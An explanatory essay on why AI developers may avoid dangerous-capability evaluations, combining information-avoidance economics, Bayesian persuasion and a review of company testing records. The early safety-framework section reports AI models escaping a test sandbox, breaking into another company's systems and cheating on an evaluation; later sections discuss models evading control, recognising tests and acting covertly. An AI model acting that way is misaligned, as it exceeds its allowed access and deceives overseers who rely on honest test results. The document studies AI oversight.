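# Why AI developers may avoid testing for dangerous capabilities, and whether regulators can persuade them to test by staging what they disclose

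## What does it mean for an AI developer to avoid knowing what its model can do?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or carry out such harm itself. The companies that build the most capable models test their own models, and many have promised burdensome precautions if the results show dangerous capabilities. A company can avoid learning of such results by not running the tests. Similarly, some patients refuse medical tests that could help them. In *Information Greenhouse*, Chen (2026) works out how a doctor could persuade such a patient by settling beforehand what to tell him and when. Judging whether a regulator could do the same with a reluctant AI developer requires ideas from both fields.

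### The tests

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill "dangerous" only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment, for example, doesn't supply the centrifuges needed to do it. A useful evaluation therefore specifies a particular actor, such as a novice or a well-equipped laboratory, and measures how much further that actor gets with the model than without it. An alignment test instead checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but even a model that follows instructions perfectly can be dangerous if the person giving them means harm.

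What a developer learns about its model can depend heavily on what the testers choose to measure. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory study of 153 people, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multistage work. A developer that ran only one of these tests would be alarmed or fairly calm depending on which one it ran.

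Developers' own staff do much of the testing. Outside evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisations Apollo Research and METR, though outsiders often have only limited access to the models. Much of this testing has taken place just before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can misbehave during training. METR wanted developers to test, at a minimum, before letting their own staff use a model widely.

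Events have since strengthened that argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No customer had any part in it. The incident also shows that testing can itself be risky, which gives a developer at least one good reason to postpone a test until it can contain the model.

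### What a bad result sets in motion

Most large developers now have a safety framework, a published policy built around "if-then commitments" to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

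Companies differ a great deal in what comes after the "then". Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company does not release a model it rates "high" and stops developing one it rates "critical". NVIDIA requires a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee for a model with its highest risk score. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group of safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership takes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

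In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after several days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it did not have enough evidence to rule it out. Several developers had described their position in much the same terms in 2025, so in practice a "bad result" often means only that the developer could not rule out a dangerous capability.

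The evaluation's consequences were still burdensome for OpenAI, which paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that as part of the wider effort the company had halted one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Not all of these measures resulted from the evaluation alone, since the Hugging Face break-in prompted many of them too. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by 1 September the company was planning a broad release that kept the strongest cyber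 tools for a small group of testers.

When a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer is restricted mainly by promises that it wrote and can rewrite, although the European Union and California have begun to require some of the promised practices by law. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February, Anthropic (2026) substantially revised the policy, which it describes as voluntary.

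### Two motives for not looking

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) collects a large body of evidence that people turn down information. In standard economics nobody should pay to stay ignorant, because information helps people make better decisions and they can ignore it if they find it useless. A refusal counts as active avoidance in the paper only if the person knows the information is available and would decline it even if it were free.

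One of the experiments they describe meets both conditions. Researchers offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants thought was more serious. Expense cannot explain this, because people lost money by refusing. The result was also useful, because a person who knows she carries a virus can take care not to pass it on.

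The usual explanation is anticipatory utility, the satisfaction or distress that a person feels now from beliefs about what will happen later. A woman who has not had the test can go on hoping. The test would replace that hope with either relief or certain bad news. If the bad news would hurt more than the relief would please, she feels better today not knowing, however much it may harm her later. Information avoidance, in the narrow sense that matters for Chen's theory, means declining useful information, even though it is free or cheap, because of how it would feel to have it.

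Information avoidance is common enough to be a practical problem. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six further datasets and estimated that about 30% of people avoid medical information or are likely to. The rate was 24% for diabetes and about 40% for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, which are incurable. We would expect this pattern if people avoid information out of dread, but the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies and has an uncertainty range of 2% to 81%.

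People also stay ignorant for practical rather than emotional reasons, which is called strategic ignorance. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who decides not to ask the workers whether they would accept management's first offer, because he can bargain more convincingly for a better one if he doesn't know they would settle for little. The law can also reward ignorance when it punishes people for negligence only if they knew of a danger or could reasonably have known. The term fits a developer that skips a test because a bad result would delay a product or turn up later in a lawsuit.

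Golman and colleagues classify both kinds of refusal as information avoidance, but they need separate names here because they call for different remedies. A comforting message might calm someone who dreads a result, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A company may also skip an evaluation simply because it would rather use the staff, time and computing power for something else, which is not information avoidance.

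A missing result looks much the same to an outsider in all three cases. Even in medicine, one has to ask people why they didn't get their results. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had been tested never came back for the result, and only 23% of that group said that fear had kept them away.

### Changing behaviour with true information

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much one person can influence another's decision just by choosing what information comes to light, without paying, punishing or lying. Their theory has a "sender", who arranges the information, and a "receiver", who acts on it. The receiver starts with a prior belief, the probability she gives to something before she hears any news. After hearing the news, she updates the prior according to the laws of probability to reach a posterior belief. A signal is a rule,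 fixed in advance, that sets how likely each message is in each possible state of the world. The receiver knows both the rule and the message.

In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge, and both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

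Suppose there are 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits all 100. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains what he can do instead using two bins, one for each label the investigation can give a defendant. Suppose he makes the investigation slightly less accurate, so that 10 innocent people land in the "convict" bin with the 30 guilty ones. Three quarters of the people in that bin are guilty, so the judge still convicts them all. He can keep making the investigation less accurate until the bin holds 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she does what the prosecutor wants. If the bin held one more innocent person, she would acquit everybody.

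So the best investigation for the prosecutor labels every guilty defendant "guilty", along with three in seven of the innocent, and labels the rest "innocent". The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's belief in guilt falls to 0 for the 40% of defendants labeled "innocent" and rises to 0.5 for the 60% labeled "guilty". The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. Posteriors must average to the prior under any signal, because a rational person who expected news to push her belief in a known direction would already have moved it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the sender. It is also why the prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, and if beliefs average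 0.3, at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 of them can be that high.

Accurate information may not help the person who receives it. If the judge acquits everyone, she gets 70 of 100 verdicts right. Under the prosecutor's investigation she still gets 70 right, because all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions are correct, so only the prosecutor benefits. This matters for anyone who recommends this kind of persuasion to a public authority.

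The scheme also depends on commitment. If the prosecutor could change the 40 "innocent" reports to "guilty" after seeing them, he would. The judge would expect this, learn nothing from the reports, and go back to acquitting everyone. Sometimes the law supplies the commitment, as when American courts require prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A procedure can also supply it. For example, major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling patients.

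Commitment is harder when the sender discloses information twice and the receiver acts in between. It then requires that the sender can be held to its announced disclosure plan after the receiver has acted on it, when the sender may have good reason to say something else.

### From the clinic to the AI company

Chen's doctor speaks to the patient twice, before he decides whether to take the test and again afterwards. Two things are unknown at the start: whether he is sick, and how he would fare without treatment if he is. The test fully settles whether he is sick, so the doctor's only choice is what to disclose about how a sick patient would fare untreated. She wants the best outcome for his physical health and gives no weight to the burden of treatment or to his dread.

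The table sets out how these roles might carry over to AI.

| In Chen's medical model | Proposed counterpart | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Developer | The company that decides whether to test its model |
| Doctor | Regulator | A public body that wants the model tested and, if necessary, made safe |
| Disease | Hazardous capability | For example, the ability to break into well-defended systems unaided |
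| Medical test | Dangerous-capability evaluation | A test that reveals the capability, in reality never with certainty |
| Treatment | Safeguards | Added protections, restricted access or delay |
| Untreated prognosis | Background risk | How likely serious harm is if a hazardous model goes out without safeguards |
| Disclosure before and after the test | Staged disclosure | A plan, announced beforehand, for what the regulator will reveal at each point |

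This correspondence is a proposal. Chen wrote the theory about patients and doctors, and no published work appears to apply it to AI developers.

One clear attraction of the proposal is that the regulator would not need to know what a given model can do, which nobody knows before the test. The regulator would instead need to know something about the world the developer releases the model into, such as how many people are trying to mount attacks and how well their likely targets can defend themselves.

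The comparison between the patient and the developer is the most doubtful part of the analogy. Chen's patient fears for his own health, but a developer is an organisation, and most of the people an attack would hurt do not work there.

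## How often do developers skip, delay or weaken these evaluations?

Nobody knows what share of dangerous-capability evaluations AI developers avoid, because there is no full list of the tests they could have run. The evidence comes from press coverage, surveys, outside reviews and the safety reports that companies publish with their models. A gap in this record can mean any of five things, though critics tend to call them all skipped tests. A developer may never run a test, or may run it only after releasing the model. It may test with too little effort to find what the model can do. It may run a proper test and not publish the result, or refuse to let outsiders run their own tests. The difference matters because a developer that never tests stays ignorant, like Chen's patient, while one that hides a result already knows it.

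### What nine companies reported

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, so the grades are informed opinions.

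To grade "risk assessment", the index examined one leading model from each company. The table summarises the findings. The "AI research" column covers tests of whether a model could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of stronger models.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Outside testers before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
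| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Five organisations, including UK and US government bodies | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Detailed tests | Several firms, including Apollo Research | D+ |
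| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores | None reported | None reported | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not treated as a risk test | None reported | None commissioned | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |

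The companies at the top and bottom of the table differ greatly in how they evaluate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's biology tests included 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, 108 questions on laboratory procedure that 19 PhD scientists had also answered, and a set based on 52 protocols that experts had written out. xAI reported scores on a few biology and chemistry question sets and two cyber benchmarks, and did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can find security flaws in real software. It presented this potentially dangerous capability as a sign of the model's skill rather than a safety matter, while Anthropic used the same benchmark as part of its assessment of cyber risk.

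The four companies with detailed tests also published some unwelcome results. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Opus 4.7 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, and decided that the model needed the company's stronger protections. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in both biology and cybersecurity. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, an early warning below the level the company treats as critical. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before adding safeguards, and "moderate or lower" after.

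These results are evidence, though not very strong evidence, against the idea that the leading developers generally avoid bad news. All four companies still released their models, and a company may be willing to run a test if the worst likely result is that it has to add some filters. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra is stronger evidence, because the company ran it and then had to restrict its own staff's work.

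In its Summer 2025 edition, the institute found that only three of seven firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. In the 2026 edition, Meta does too. xAI is a borderline case, as one of the institute's reviewers thought its assessment had "gaping holes". The 2026 edition also covers Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, neither of which reported any tests, so comparing percentages between the editions would hide the improvement among the original seven.

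The index relies mostly on information that companies control and the institute can't check, which the institute acknowledges is an important weakness. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would look the same in most of the table as a company that doesn't test. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies also didn't answer the survey, which might have filled some of the gaps.

### Tests never run

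A company's own admission is the most convincing evidence that it did not run a test. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing GLM-5. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the evidence shows only that they published no results.

Even the leading companies left out human uplift trials, an important kind of test that compares people working with and without a model's help. The index found none for any of the nine models. Anthropic usually lists these trials among its methods and had run two for Opus 4.6, but its report on Opus 4.7 describes only probing by experts, long tasks for the model and tests of knowledge and skill. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since its report on GPT-5. Google DeepMind did not mention one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside laboratory had run one that included the older Gemini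 2.5 Pro.

On this record, Anthropic skipped a test for Opus 4.7 and was fairly open about it. How much this matters depends on how similar Opus 4.7 is to the last model that went through a trial. Anthropic judged it roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, and if the same is true in biology, an old result is still useful. But if a company keeps making this argument, small differences between models could add up until its newest model is very different from the last one it put through a trial.

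xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the company. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, and in August xAI published a report with some results. If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran the tests but published the results late. The criticism was still fair, because the public could use the model for about six weeks without being able to see the test results.

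In the second case, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its safety report covered only the Thinking version. Critics claimed that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best model for some kinds of biological research without any safety evaluations. They became interested in the Pro models after accidentally running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro and seeing a large gain in its score.

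The critics soon corrected part of their account. GPT-5.4 Pro is probably the same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, run in a system that uses more computing power on each answer, for instance by producing several attempts and choosing the best. OpenAI had also been releasing Pro versions without separate reports since o3-pro in 2025. The critics could not rule out that OpenAI had tested the model privately, and they thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

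OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier Pro models. In its GPT-5 report, it argued that results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version, so it did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology because the model was close to the High threshold and Pro's extra computing power could raise its scores.

OpenAI published no test results for GPT-5.4 Pro, but it may still have tested the model. If it ran no tests on the Pro version, the most accurate criticism would be that it tested GPT-5.4 with less computing power than its customers could buy, which is a form of weak testing.

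### Tests run late

No entry in the index shows a company running its main tests only after a public release, though a company that did this would have little reason to advertise it. Testing that finishes after employees start using a model is better documented. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff had been using the model widely. Meta reported that its outside tests came before broad internal use, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify.

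OpenAI did things in the order METR had warned against, but the finding concerns only outside testers. OpenAI also tested early versions of GPT-5.5 itself, so the company may have known something about the model its staff were using.

Developers can also test too early. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, so the version it released was not exactly the one it had tested. The company disclosed the changes, which at least lets readers judge whether they matter.

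Some testing after release is sensible, because outsiders sometimes find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed. In April OpenAI announced a two-month contest, offering $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biology questions. Such a contest would be a poor substitute for testing before release.

### Tests too weak to find the capability

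A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. They can give the model software tools, let it reason for longer, allow it many attempts, or use a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. If they do none of this, a capable model may look harmless.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each describe several of these methods. xAI reports only that it used versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards, and its reviewers thought the elicitation was weak. The company also used only the text questions from a virology test that normally includes images. The other four companies don't describe any elicitation.

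The leading companies also took shortcuts, often for understandable reasons. Meta ran sensitive biology tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and described the scores as lower bounds on what the model could do. Google DeepMind dropped two of the seven tasks in a test of AI research ability because they needed internet access. Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Opus 4.7 at default effort with extended reasoning turned off, although the model had a separate tool for thinking through problems. Isolating a model during a dangerous test is a reasonable precaution, especially after the Hugging Face break-in, but it makes a low score less reassuring because an attacker would not face the same restrictions.

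A test can also be too easy. Many cyber evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model tries to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one such set on its first try, and GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's set that the results could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added harder tests. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated networks and search for unknown flaws in widely used software such as web browsers. OpenAI rated the model below Critical partly because the model could not produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real targets unaided.

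In other areas, companies draw conclusions about abilities that they can measure only indirectly. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it has no evidence that the model has the "long-range autonomy" it would need to escape the company's control or sabotage its research. Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to keep working towards a goal for a long time without help. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if the tests would probably have detected the ability. The tests that the index lists beside this statement mostly concern deception, scheming and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI also tested the model's skill in research and engineering, including how well it could find 41 real errors from the company's own experiments. That is useful evidence, but finding errors falls short of carrying out a long plan alone. METR has assessed OpenAI's models for loss of control,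 but it did not test GPT-5.5 directly.

Anthropic's safety reports have drawn similar criticism. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting in October. This part argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the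 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review covered an alignment argument, but capability tests matter a great deal to that argument. If the main reason to feel safe is that the models can't do very much, the tests of what they can do have to be good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists two reasons why they might not be. The models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

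The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without wider access to the company's evidence. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic ran many tests and submitted its argument to critics who found it weak, which is quite different from a company that does not test for dangerous capabilities.

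### Tests run but not published

Outside testers often learn more than they can tell the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish details of their work on an unreleased model. OpenAI also has the final say over what its own safety reports include. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what outside testers found. But OpenAI reported that some evaluators, including the British and American government institutes in some cases, themselves prefer to keep their full findings private.

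METR had much greater access in November than in October, including to a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

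Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its wider findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed this evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

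Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to competitors. But the removals make it harder for others to check METR's judgment. They don't show that Anthropic was avoiding information, because the company already had the evidence and gave it to a critic.

### Outside testing refused

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK's AI Security Institute while giving similar American organisations access. Until then, the institute had never missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Earlier that year it had tested Opus 4.7 for cyber capabilities and signs of misalignment.

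About two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The request is a possible explanation for Anthropic's conduct, other than that it was avoiding a demanding examiner.

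Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the White House's request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. It is unclear from the news reports exactly when the request reached Anthropic, and therefore whether the company would have submitted the model without it.

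The policy lasted only until October, when the British government announced that its institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

The evidence in this case shows that a developer withheld a model from one outside tester, the British institute, probably at the request of the developer's own government, but not that the model went untested. The case also shows how fragile voluntary testing can be, since the institute could not require the developer to provide access.

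### What the records cannot show about motive

The Mythos case also shows the risk of guessing motives from a missing test. The known facts about what Anthropic had done barely changed between the first reports and Politico's story, but the most likely reason for it changed completely. Most of the gaps in the public record have had no similar follow-up story.

Mistral's row in the table, for example, could be empty for several reasons. The company may have run no tests, or run them and kept the results private. It may have decided its model was too weak to be dangerous, or feared what it would find. A company's own explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because a decision made for the stated reason may also suit the company in other ways. Anthropic could have removed METR's evidence purely to protect its secrets and still have been glad that nobody else would see it.

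Distinguishing information avoidance from other motives would require evidence about the people who made the decision. Company reports and news stories can show that a result is missing, but they rarely reveal whether anyone proposed the test, what the staff expected it to find, or whether the staff would have run it if it had required no money or effort.

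## How can dread make a person refuse a useful test?

Economists have studied the avoidance of bad news mostly in individual patients, and whether an organisation can feel dread is a separate question. They can say exactly when dread would lead a sensible person to refuse a free and useful test, and they have some evidence that distinguishes dread from other reasons for refusing.

### Caring about what one believes

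Standard economic theory counts only what eventually happens to a person. If a woman will fall ill at 60, her fifties count the same in the theory whether she spends them hopeful or frightened. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the theory to cover feelings that people have before they know how things will turn out. In this version, a person still weighs each possibility by its probability and picks the option with the best average, but her states of mind now count along with her physical outcomes.

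Caplin and Leahy showed that these feelings can make someone's choices inconsistent over time. A woman deciding whether to take a test may face years of worry, and she takes that worry into account. By the time she needs treatment, the waiting is over and only her health is at stake, so she may wish she had taken the test. Their own example was about investors and asset prices, but they and other economists soon applied the idea to medicine.

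In Chen's notation, v is a person's prospects, such as his probability of ending up healthy, and φ(v) is how good it feels now to have those prospects. If the graph of φ is a straight line, a ten-percentage-point rise in his chance of health always lifts his spirits by the same amount, and his feelings don't affect whether he seeks information. He avoids information if φ is concave, meaning that the graph is steep when his prospects are poor and flattens as they improve. Chen explains this shape as the diminishing value of hope. Going from a 10% chance of health to 20% lifts a person's spirits more than going from 80% to 90%.

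### A worked example

Let φ(v) = √v, which is concave, and suppose a man has an even chance of being sick. If he isn't sick, he is certain to end up healthy, so v = 1. If he is sick, his chance of ending up healthy is 16%, so v = 0.16. Without a test, his overall chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58, and living with that belief is worth √0.58, or about 0.76.

If he takes the test, he has an even chance of good news, worth √1 = 1, and of bad news, worth √0.16 = 0.4, for an average of 0.70. The test doesn't change his overall 58% chance of being healthy, but he expects to feel worse if he takes it. Bad news would lower how he feels by 0.36, while good news would raise it by only 0.24. The same is true for every concave φ, because φ of the average outcome is higher than the average of φ over the outcomes (Jensen's inequality).

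The man will find out eventually anyway, when he falls ill or doesn't. If he refuses the test, he spends the time until then at 0.76 instead of taking a gamble worth 0.70 on average.

So far the test has had no practical use. Now suppose there is a treatment he can have only if he has tested positive. The table shows how his choice depends on how well the treatment works.

| Chance of health if sick and treated | Overall chance of health with the test | Value of taking the test | Value of refusing | His choice |
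|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (treatment is useless) | 58% | 0.70 | 0.76 | Refuse |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.76 | Refuse |
| 36% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.76 | Take the test |
| 64% | 82% | 0.90 | 0.76 | Take the test |

A man who felt no dread would take a free test if the treatment helped at all. This man takes it only if the treatment raises a sick person's chance of health from 16% to at least about 27%. If it helps less than that, he refuses a test that would make him healthier on average. Chen's doctor tries to sway this decision by influencing what the patient believes about his prospects if he is sick.

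Dread also makes a person more easily deterred by small obstacles, such as a fee or a long journey to the clinic. When the treatment gives a 36% chance, the test is worth 0.80 to the man, the same as a 64% chance of health with no test to face. That is a gain of six percentage points over the 58% he has now, whereas a man without dread would count the full ten-point gain, from 58% to 68%. The frightened man would therefore be put off sooner. So we can't conclude that people aren't afraid just because fewer of them take a test when its price goes up.

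### What an anxious patient will and won't avoid

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, worked out this trade-off for a patient who can learn her diagnosis for free. He writes s for the best health she can reach given her diagnosis, if she gets the right treatment. If she doesn't know the diagnosis, she has to pick whatever treatment is best on average, and she loses an amount of health, l, when it turns out to be the wrong one. With E for the average over all possible diagnoses, she refuses to find out if

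φ(E[s]) − E[φ(s)] > φ(E[s]) − φ(E[s − l]).

The left side is the dread, meaning how much worse the person expects to feel from resolving the uncertainty. The right side is the benefit of better treatment. In the example above, when treatment gives a 25% chance of health, the dread is 0.041 and the benefit is 0.029, so the man refuses. At 36%, the dread is 0.025 and the benefit is 0.063, so he accepts. A better treatment makes the test more useful and also makes a bad result less bad.

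Kőszegi proves that a patient will always want the diagnosis, however frightened she is, if the worst one, properly treated, would leave her at least as well off as she expects to be without knowing. In the example, this happens once treatment gives a sick man at least a 58% chance, because even bad news would then leave his prospects no worse than they are today. Below that, someone sufficiently afraid of the worst news would refuse the test.

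Anxiety can't explain every kind of neglect. If doctors can fully cure every condition a patient might have, no diagnosis is worse news than another, so she has no reason to avoid finding out. Kőszegi's example is diarrhoea, which is easy to cure whether it comes from food poisoning or a virus. Anxiety also can't explain why people fail to wash their hands or put on sunscreen, because neither requires learning anything upsetting first.

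He also proves that patients will almost never avoid small pieces of useful news, because even a curved graph is nearly straight over a short stretch. With a smooth curve like the square root, halving the size of the possible news cuts the dread to about a quarter but the benefit only to about half, provided that a slightly wrong treatment does a proportionate amount of harm. So when the news is small enough, the benefit outweighs the dread. A woman might see her doctor about an inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer, but stay away when she finds a lump.

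This is the opposite of what we would expect if patients only compared the cost of a visit with its medical benefit, since people with serious symptoms have the most to gain. Kőszegi cites some evidence for this pattern. In one study, women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a professional than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. In another, women with a family history of breast cancer tended to wait longer than women without one.

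Kőszegi shows that, under certain assumptions, an anxious patient will go either to the best doctor available or to none, rather than to a worse doctor who would tell her less. If she can bear to learn a lot from a mediocre doctor, the little that a slightly better one would add is worth having too, and the same reasoning applies at each step up. But this requires her aversion to information to be the same across the whole range of her beliefs. A patient who can cope with moderately bad news and is terrified only of the very worst might prefer to learn something but not everything, which matters for anyone considering a deliberately less precise test.

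### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder with no cure. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually develops the disease. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone has the gene.

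Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not taken the test when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. In that time about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before they showed any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and the appointments that most centres require may have doubled the total cost.

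The result would have been useful to them. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and much more likely to make major changes to their finances. Those who didn't know generally behaved like people without the gene, even after developing some symptoms.

People with few symptoms judged their risk about right, but estimates rose much too slowly as symptoms got worse. Untested people whose examining clinicians were at least 99% sure they had the disease put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them thought there was no chance that they had the gene.

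Kőszegi's theory doesn't account for this, because his patient believes whatever the evidence supports. Oster and colleagues prefer a theory of "optimal expectations", in which a person who hasn't taken the test can persuade herself that she is healthy but must then plan her life as if she were. They give a value of 1 to being healthy and having planned for it, 0 to being sick and having planned for that, and −Ω to being sick after planning for health. Looking forward to an outcome is worth a fraction δ of experiencing it.

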